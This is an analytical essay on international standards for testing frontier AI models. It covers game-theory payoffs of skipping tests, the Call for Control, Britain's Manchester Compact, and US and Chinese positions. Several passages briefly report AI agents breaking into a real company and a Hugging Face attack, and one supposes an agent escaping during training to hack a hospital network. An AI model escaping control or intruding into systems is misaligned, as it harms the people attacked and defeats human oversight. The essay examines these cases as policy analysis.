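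Voluntary commitments are also easier to revise as the science changes. The Commission plans to review its Code at least every two years, and signatories have to sign any new version separately, whereas a developer can immediately replace its own tests with better or worse ones. A law could keep most of this flexibility by letting developers tighten their rules at once but requiring notice, and perhaps a regulator's approval, before they loosen them.

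Developers may be more candid with voluntary testers than with regulators. A developer may show a voluntary tester an embarrassing transcript to get help with the problem. If the tester could fine it, the developer might hand over only what the law required, after legal review. AISI's voluntary testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities, and developers might cooperate less if AISI became a regulator.

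This is a real drawback, but governments can reduce it without making the duties voluntary. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes through a confidential system that NASA runs, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, though the safety rules remain binding. A frontier AI regulator could offer similar protection to developers that reported a failed safeguard, while still penalizing those that hid one.

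### The case against them

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, objects only to the Paris Declaration's lack of accountability, not to its content. He told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such a text "will never work" without regulators to follow up. "Never" goes too far, since developers have published frameworks and paused training without a legal order. Still, adding stricter tests to the declaration wouldn't answer his objection.

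Voluntary commitments also cover only the developers that sign them. Meta has signed neither the EU's Code nor the Paris Declaration, and a developer that planned to release a model with little testing could decline to sign any such text. The commitments therefore tend to cover the companies that need them least, and those companies can withdraw. A law applies to developers whether or not they agree to it, and a developer that dislikes the law has to persuade a legislature to change it.

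Competition can undermine a promise even when everyone has signed and nobody wants to break it.

### When a promise to test holds

Suppose developers A and B have each promised to test a new model for a month before releasing it. The table gives invented figures for their profits from that release, in millions of euros.

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 60, B earns 130 |
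| **A skips the test** | A earns 130, B earns 60 | A earns 80, B earns 80 |

If only one developer skips the test, it reaches the market a month early and takes customers from its rival. If both skip it, neither gains a lead, and both lose money when faults appear in their untested models.

If B tests, A earns 130 by skipping and 100 by testing. If B skips, A earns 80 by skipping and 60 by testing. Skipping earns A more in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 80 each. They would have earned 100 each if both had kept their promises. Signing the promise makes no difference because it doesn't change the profits.

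A developer that skips testing while its rival tests gains €30 million. Testing becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the expected penalty for skipping (the fine times the chance of paying it) is more than €30 million. If a developer that skips has a 25% chance of paying, the fine has to exceed €120 million (30 ÷ 0.25). If better inspection raised that chance to 50%, the fine would only have to exceed €60 million.

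If the penalty is slightly too small, one developer will probably test and the other will skip testing. Suppose the expected penalty is €25 million. A developer whose rival tests would earn €105 million by skipping (130 − 25), compared with €100 million by testing. A developer whose rival skips would earn €55 million by skipping (80 − 25), compared with €60 million by testing. The developer that tests would therefore earn €60 million, while the one that skips would earn €105 million.

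Developers can also keep their promises without the threat of a fine. Suppose customers avoid a developer they know has skipped a test, so that skipping alone earns 90 instead of 130. A now does better by testing if B tests, but still does better by skipping if B skips. Each developer will keep its promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A public promise is useful here, and an outside auditor who confirmed that both had tested would help even without the power to punish them.

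Repeated competition can have a similar effect. Return to the original figures, and suppose that once either developer notices the other skipping a test, both skip on every later release. A developer that skips gains 30 now but loses 20 on each release after its rival finds out. Let w be how much a developer values its next release compared with the current one, and q the chance that the rival notices a skipped test. The promise holds if

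w ≥ 30 ÷ (30 + 20q).

w has to be at least 0.6 if the rival always notices, and at least 0.75 if it notices half the time. Secrecy therefore makes the promise harder to sustain. So does the belief that the next model will decide who leads the industry, because a developer that believes this cares little about later releases. Frontier developers release models often, which should help, but several of them also say they are in a race.

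### What the payoffs leave out

In the model, a damaged reputation only loses a developer customers, but a developer that breaks a safety promise may also lose employees and investors. Some executives would also want to test a dangerous AI model even if testing lost the company money. Both factors could make promises more reliable than the table suggests, though reputation matters only if people find out about the breach.

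Liability can act much like a fine. If skipping the test raises the chance of a €3.5 billion damages claim by one percentage point, it adds €35 million in expected costs, enough to make testing worthwhile in the original example. But victims would have to trace the harm to the model and win in court, and a company can't pay out more than it has. In the Paris Declaration, published on Government.nl, the signatory governments recognised that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they didn't agree on what those laws should say.

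The table also includes only the developers' profits. An attack that shut down hospitals would harm patients far more than either company, so a result that suits both developers could still be terrible for the public. Governments therefore have a reason to require testing even when developers would lose money by doing it.

A developer facing a penalty for not testing might run the cheapest test that qualifies, for instance 20 attempts with a poor harness, and earn nearly as much as if it had skipped the test. The penalty would therefore achieve little unless the law also specified what counts as a test.

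Finally, a third developer may operate in a country with no penalty. If it skips its tests and takes €30 million in profit from each of A and B whether or not they test, the penalty would still make testing the better choice for both. But each would earn €70 million instead of €100 million, which would give them a strong reason to press their governments to drop the rule.

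## Which governments would take part

Penalties for skipping tests work less well if developers can operate from a country without them, so the standards' effectiveness depends heavily on which governments join. Dozens of governments have asked for common standards. The US and China, home to most of the leading developers, have agreed to hold talks about AI but haven't agreed on any requirement for developers.

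### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories make three requests.

| Addressed to | Request | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access | Who would make the testing mandatory |
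| Governments and regional organisations | Coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation | What the standards would contain, and who would pay for the help |
| UN members | Build on existing bodies and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Which capabilities count, and what the states would do once they met |

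The Call's first request should be addressed to governments rather than companies. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories don't commit to passing a law that would do so. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call doesn't create a UN agency or a testing regime, or set any thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the Call doesn't mention inspectors.

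At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why some press counts differ. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explains in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

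Only five of the G20's 19 member countries were among the Call's original signatories. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Not all of these governments oppose the idea. The UK, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, and the Call remains open to new signatories.

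Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the signatories are taking the wrong approach. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the US could already enforce European law and existing laws against hacking. He expects the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions to quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

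Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate new ones. The European Commission can already test models and fine developers. In the United States, prosecutors would have to be willing to bring cases. Hacking laws also mostly apply after an intrusion, and they don't require the testing that might have prevented it.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The day after the Call, Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when, he said, small working groups succeeded in setting principles for each country to put into effect (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026).

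On 30 November, Burnham named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. It would rest on his four guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He also offered other countries AISI's expertise, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A government without its own testers may find this expertise more useful than the guardrails.

| Date | Event |
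|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 leaders meet in Miami, and Britain takes over the presidency from the US. AISI's proposed standards are due before the meeting |
| 15 December 2026 | The UN General Assembly holds its informal meeting on responsible AI |
| 2027 | Britain leads the G20 negotiations |
| 27–28 November 2027 | Burnham hopes to secure the compact at the Manchester summit |

As of 4 December 2026, neither of that month's meetings had taken place. The Miami meeting may make Burnham's task harder, because G20 leaders are due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles there, a set of American guidelines that members unanimously endorsed in September. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that these non-binding guidelines favour separate rules for each sector and advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. They also urge governments to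 consider what is lost by delaying a useful product.

The compact could still fit these principles, because existing institutes could carry out independent checks without a new regulator. But any government that disliked a draft could cite the principles against it, and Britain has endorsed them too.

Few people know what form the compact will take. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". The article draws an unflattering comparison with the Ukraine coalition of the same name, which has spent nearly two years working towards a postwar security arrangement that still doesn't exist.

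*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a piece for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, is more hopeful. It argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the US and China on board. Krasodomski and the sceptics therefore agree that the main obstacle is getting those two countries to take part. The American government's opposition to international rules also weakens Burnham's comparison with 2008, when the US was at the centre of the crisis and hosted the first G20 leaders' summit to deal with it.

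Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids passing a law that Parliament might soon have to rewrite. But it means asking other governments to support independent checks that Britain doesn't yet require, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Parliament waits for the Manchester summit, a British law is unlikely to take effect before 2028.

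### The American position

Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as the Associated Press reported. At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected global rules for AI.

His administration's main argument is economic. When the G20 ministers met in September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the US wanted more growth and innovation around the world. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued at the same event that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, because the technology is still taking shape. He wants companies to be responsible for the safety of their products.

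This has some merit, since early rules can lock in bad tests. An American government might also reasonably fear that its own developers would obey a standard while Chinese developers secretly ignored it. But Huang's distinction is less helpful than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company by the time he spoke. A regulator that waits for actual harm would also be too late to recall published model weights.

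The US is still willing to make narrower arrangements. In June, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Burnham has announced a partnership with the US to protect critical infrastructure, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent plans to exchange testing practices with China. The US can shape each of these arrangements separately, whereas a common standard would limit its own choices too. It might therefore accept a shared way to measure models' cyberattack ability long before a shared limit on it.

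### China's position

China has supported international governance of AI on paper for several years. In its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for a testing system based on risk levels and said AI should always remain under human control. It also supported discussions at the UN about an institution to govern AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development.

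In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. In an action plan published at the same time, China supported technical standards through ISO, IEC and the ITU and promised to help developing countries. Neither the proposal nor the plan would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or set a threshold at which a developer has to stop.

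Judging by these documents, China is closer to the Call for Control than the US is, at least in principle. It is much less certain that China would accept outside checks. Its government also uses AI rules for political purposes. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a policy brief from a Dutch research institute, notes that China requires AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". An international standard would have a better chance of being adopted if it covered dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and left out what models may say about politics.

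China has its own reasons to distrust American proposals. Eastland reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster accused the US of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China access to its most powerful models. The US already restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, so a worldwide cap on training could look like a way to keep China behind. A requirement to test finished models would be easier for China to accept, because it would apply equally to whichever country was ahead.

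### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The US includes "Super Intelligence" in the dialogue's name, while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Both countries have endorsed the Carolina Principles.

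None of these agreements obliges a developer to test a model, but the incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during training and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody ordered the attack, before Beijing decides how to respond. Both governments would need staff who can answer quickly, and they would have to agree on which incidents to report and accept uncertain messages. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents, so an honest first message might be that the US didn't yet know who was responsible.

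American and Chinese testers could exchange testing practices by running the same cyberattack tasks on an open-weight model and comparing their results, as the Network's members did. This would reveal nothing about their most advanced systems. They would probably not share their best methods of drawing out dangerous abilities, because those methods could also help an attacker. But they could still agree on a report format and scoring rule that a later standard could use.

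### A standard without one or both

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. By these figures, a standard joined by every country except the US would cover roughly 25% of that capacity, and one joined by every country except China would cover roughly 85%.

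| Who stays out | Capacity covered | What the standard would miss |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 85% | Training and internal use in China |
| The US | About 25% | Training and internal use at most of the leading developers |
| Both | About 10% | Nearly all frontier development |

A standard that China didn't join would still apply to most of the leading developers, so it could do a lot of good. But if testing delayed American releases and Chinese developers caught up, the US government would come under pressure to leave. Members could agree in advance to review the rules if a developer outside the agreement released an equally capable model. That would make joining safer, though members could also use the review as an excuse to weaken the rules whenever a competitor did well.

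An international standard would be much weaker without the US. Rules on what can be sold in Europe would give Europeans some protection from an American product, but very little from an accident during its development.

If the US and China both stayed out, the remaining members would mainly be writing rules for imported models. They could still protect their own hospitals and government offices by buying only tested models. The US or China could also adopt the finished standards after a serious incident, when politicians might want to act within weeks.

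### What other countries can still do

A government's most obvious source of influence over developers is its country's market. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and expects a testing rule to cost it $3 billion by delaying releases. If the only country with the rule provides 2% of that revenue, or $1 billion, the developer loses less by leaving that market than by complying. If 15 such countries adopt the same rule, leaving would cost it $15 billion, so it does better by complying. The rule has to be the same in each country, because 15 different tests could cost far more than $3 billion.

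As with certification, excluding a model hurts the countries that exclude it and can invite retaliation. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) presents Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June as a sign that access to powerful AI is becoming a governance decision. If the US disliked a group's testing rule, it could restrict members' access to models, or offer "trusted partner" status to members that dropped the rule.

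Good testers give a country a different kind of influence, because developers want to know about flaws in their models. Testers can also examine some models without anyone's permission, such as Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights that AISI assessed with its American counterpart. Britain therefore has an easier legal route to testing a Chinese open-weight model than an unreleased American one. For the American model, it depends on the developer's cooperation and, as the 17-day interruption in September showed, on the White House. Skill at testing does not give AISI the power to stop either model's release.

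A few countries control essential parts of the chip supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes with them. In theory, these suppliers could sell only to customers that followed a testing standard.

Cutting off chip supplies would be a poor way to enforce an international standard. Stopping sales of ASML's machines would reduce chip production only gradually and would not affect chips already running in data centres. It would also hurt companies in the supplier countries. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports opposition in the Netherlands to a new measure to curb China's access to chips. Restricting supplies to the US would be even harder, because ASML relies on American parts and Taiwan relies on American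 military support.

Smaller powers could also build frontier models together. The Paris Peace Forum argues that this is feasible if they pool computing power, skilled people and data, and it counts more than €20 billion in existing and planned European computing projects. France and the Netherlands call for European action on developing and getting access to frontier models (Government of the Netherlands, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue*, 2026). A successful project would give the participating countries a developer under their own laws and make them less dependent on Washington. It would also take years and add another competitor to the race, so the countries should commit the project to the standard they want others to follow.

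### What poorer countries ask for

Many governments worry at least as much about being left out of AI as about being harmed by it. At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for a global compact based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency. He also wanted technology to be global rather than national, and open source rather than "exclusive", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, which includes a related request for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region.

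The Network's joint exercise found that an agent can behave differently in Farsi and English, so a model that passes a test in one country might fail it in another. Wealthier members could improve a testing standard by paying for testers and computing time in countries that lack them, and using the results.

Modi's preference for open source is harder to reconcile with safety. Open weights would let Indian companies adapt a model without asking an American supplier, but nobody can recall the weights once they are released. A standard could allow open release below a capability threshold and require monitored access above it. But monitored access would let a foreign company or government cut users off, and the shutdown in June showed why that worries people. Members might therefore want a guarantee that no government will cut them off without notice and a stated security reason. The US would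 find this hard to accept, but without it, poorer countries would take on duties in exchange for access they could lose without warning.

### Starting small or starting with everyone

Consensus becomes much harder to reach as a group grows. If each government independently had a 2% chance of blocking a text, 20 governments would have a 67% chance of agreeing (0.98^20), while all 193 UN members would have a 2% chance (0.98^193). Real governments influence one another and trade concessions, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why Burnham prefers working groups.

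The UN can avoid this problem by voting, but a majority can't bind a country that refuses to join. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined since. If supporters of a UN convention on frontier AI outvoted the US and China, those two countries could likewise refuse to join.

UN membership also excludes Taiwan, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use. A small group could include it, as APEC and the World Trade Organization do, although China might then refuse to join.

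The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. Two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed it on the first day. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them. Every UN member eventually joined. The comparison has limits, because the US supported that treaty from the start and only a few companies made the chemicals, some of which were already working on substitutes.

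The Protocol also took effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. This reassured the early members that they wouldn't be acting alone. If an AI standard had a similar rule based on computing capacity, the Paris Peace Forum's figures suggest that a two-thirds threshold couldn't be met without the US, and that any threshold above 85% would also require China.

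Such a rule would address the worry about competitors, but it would let one or two governments hold up everything. It would be better to apply it only to the most burdensome duties. Ten countries could start using the same test reports and sharing news of incidents without waiting for other countries. Rules that would delay a release or halt a training run could take effect later, once the US, or both the US and China, had ratified them.
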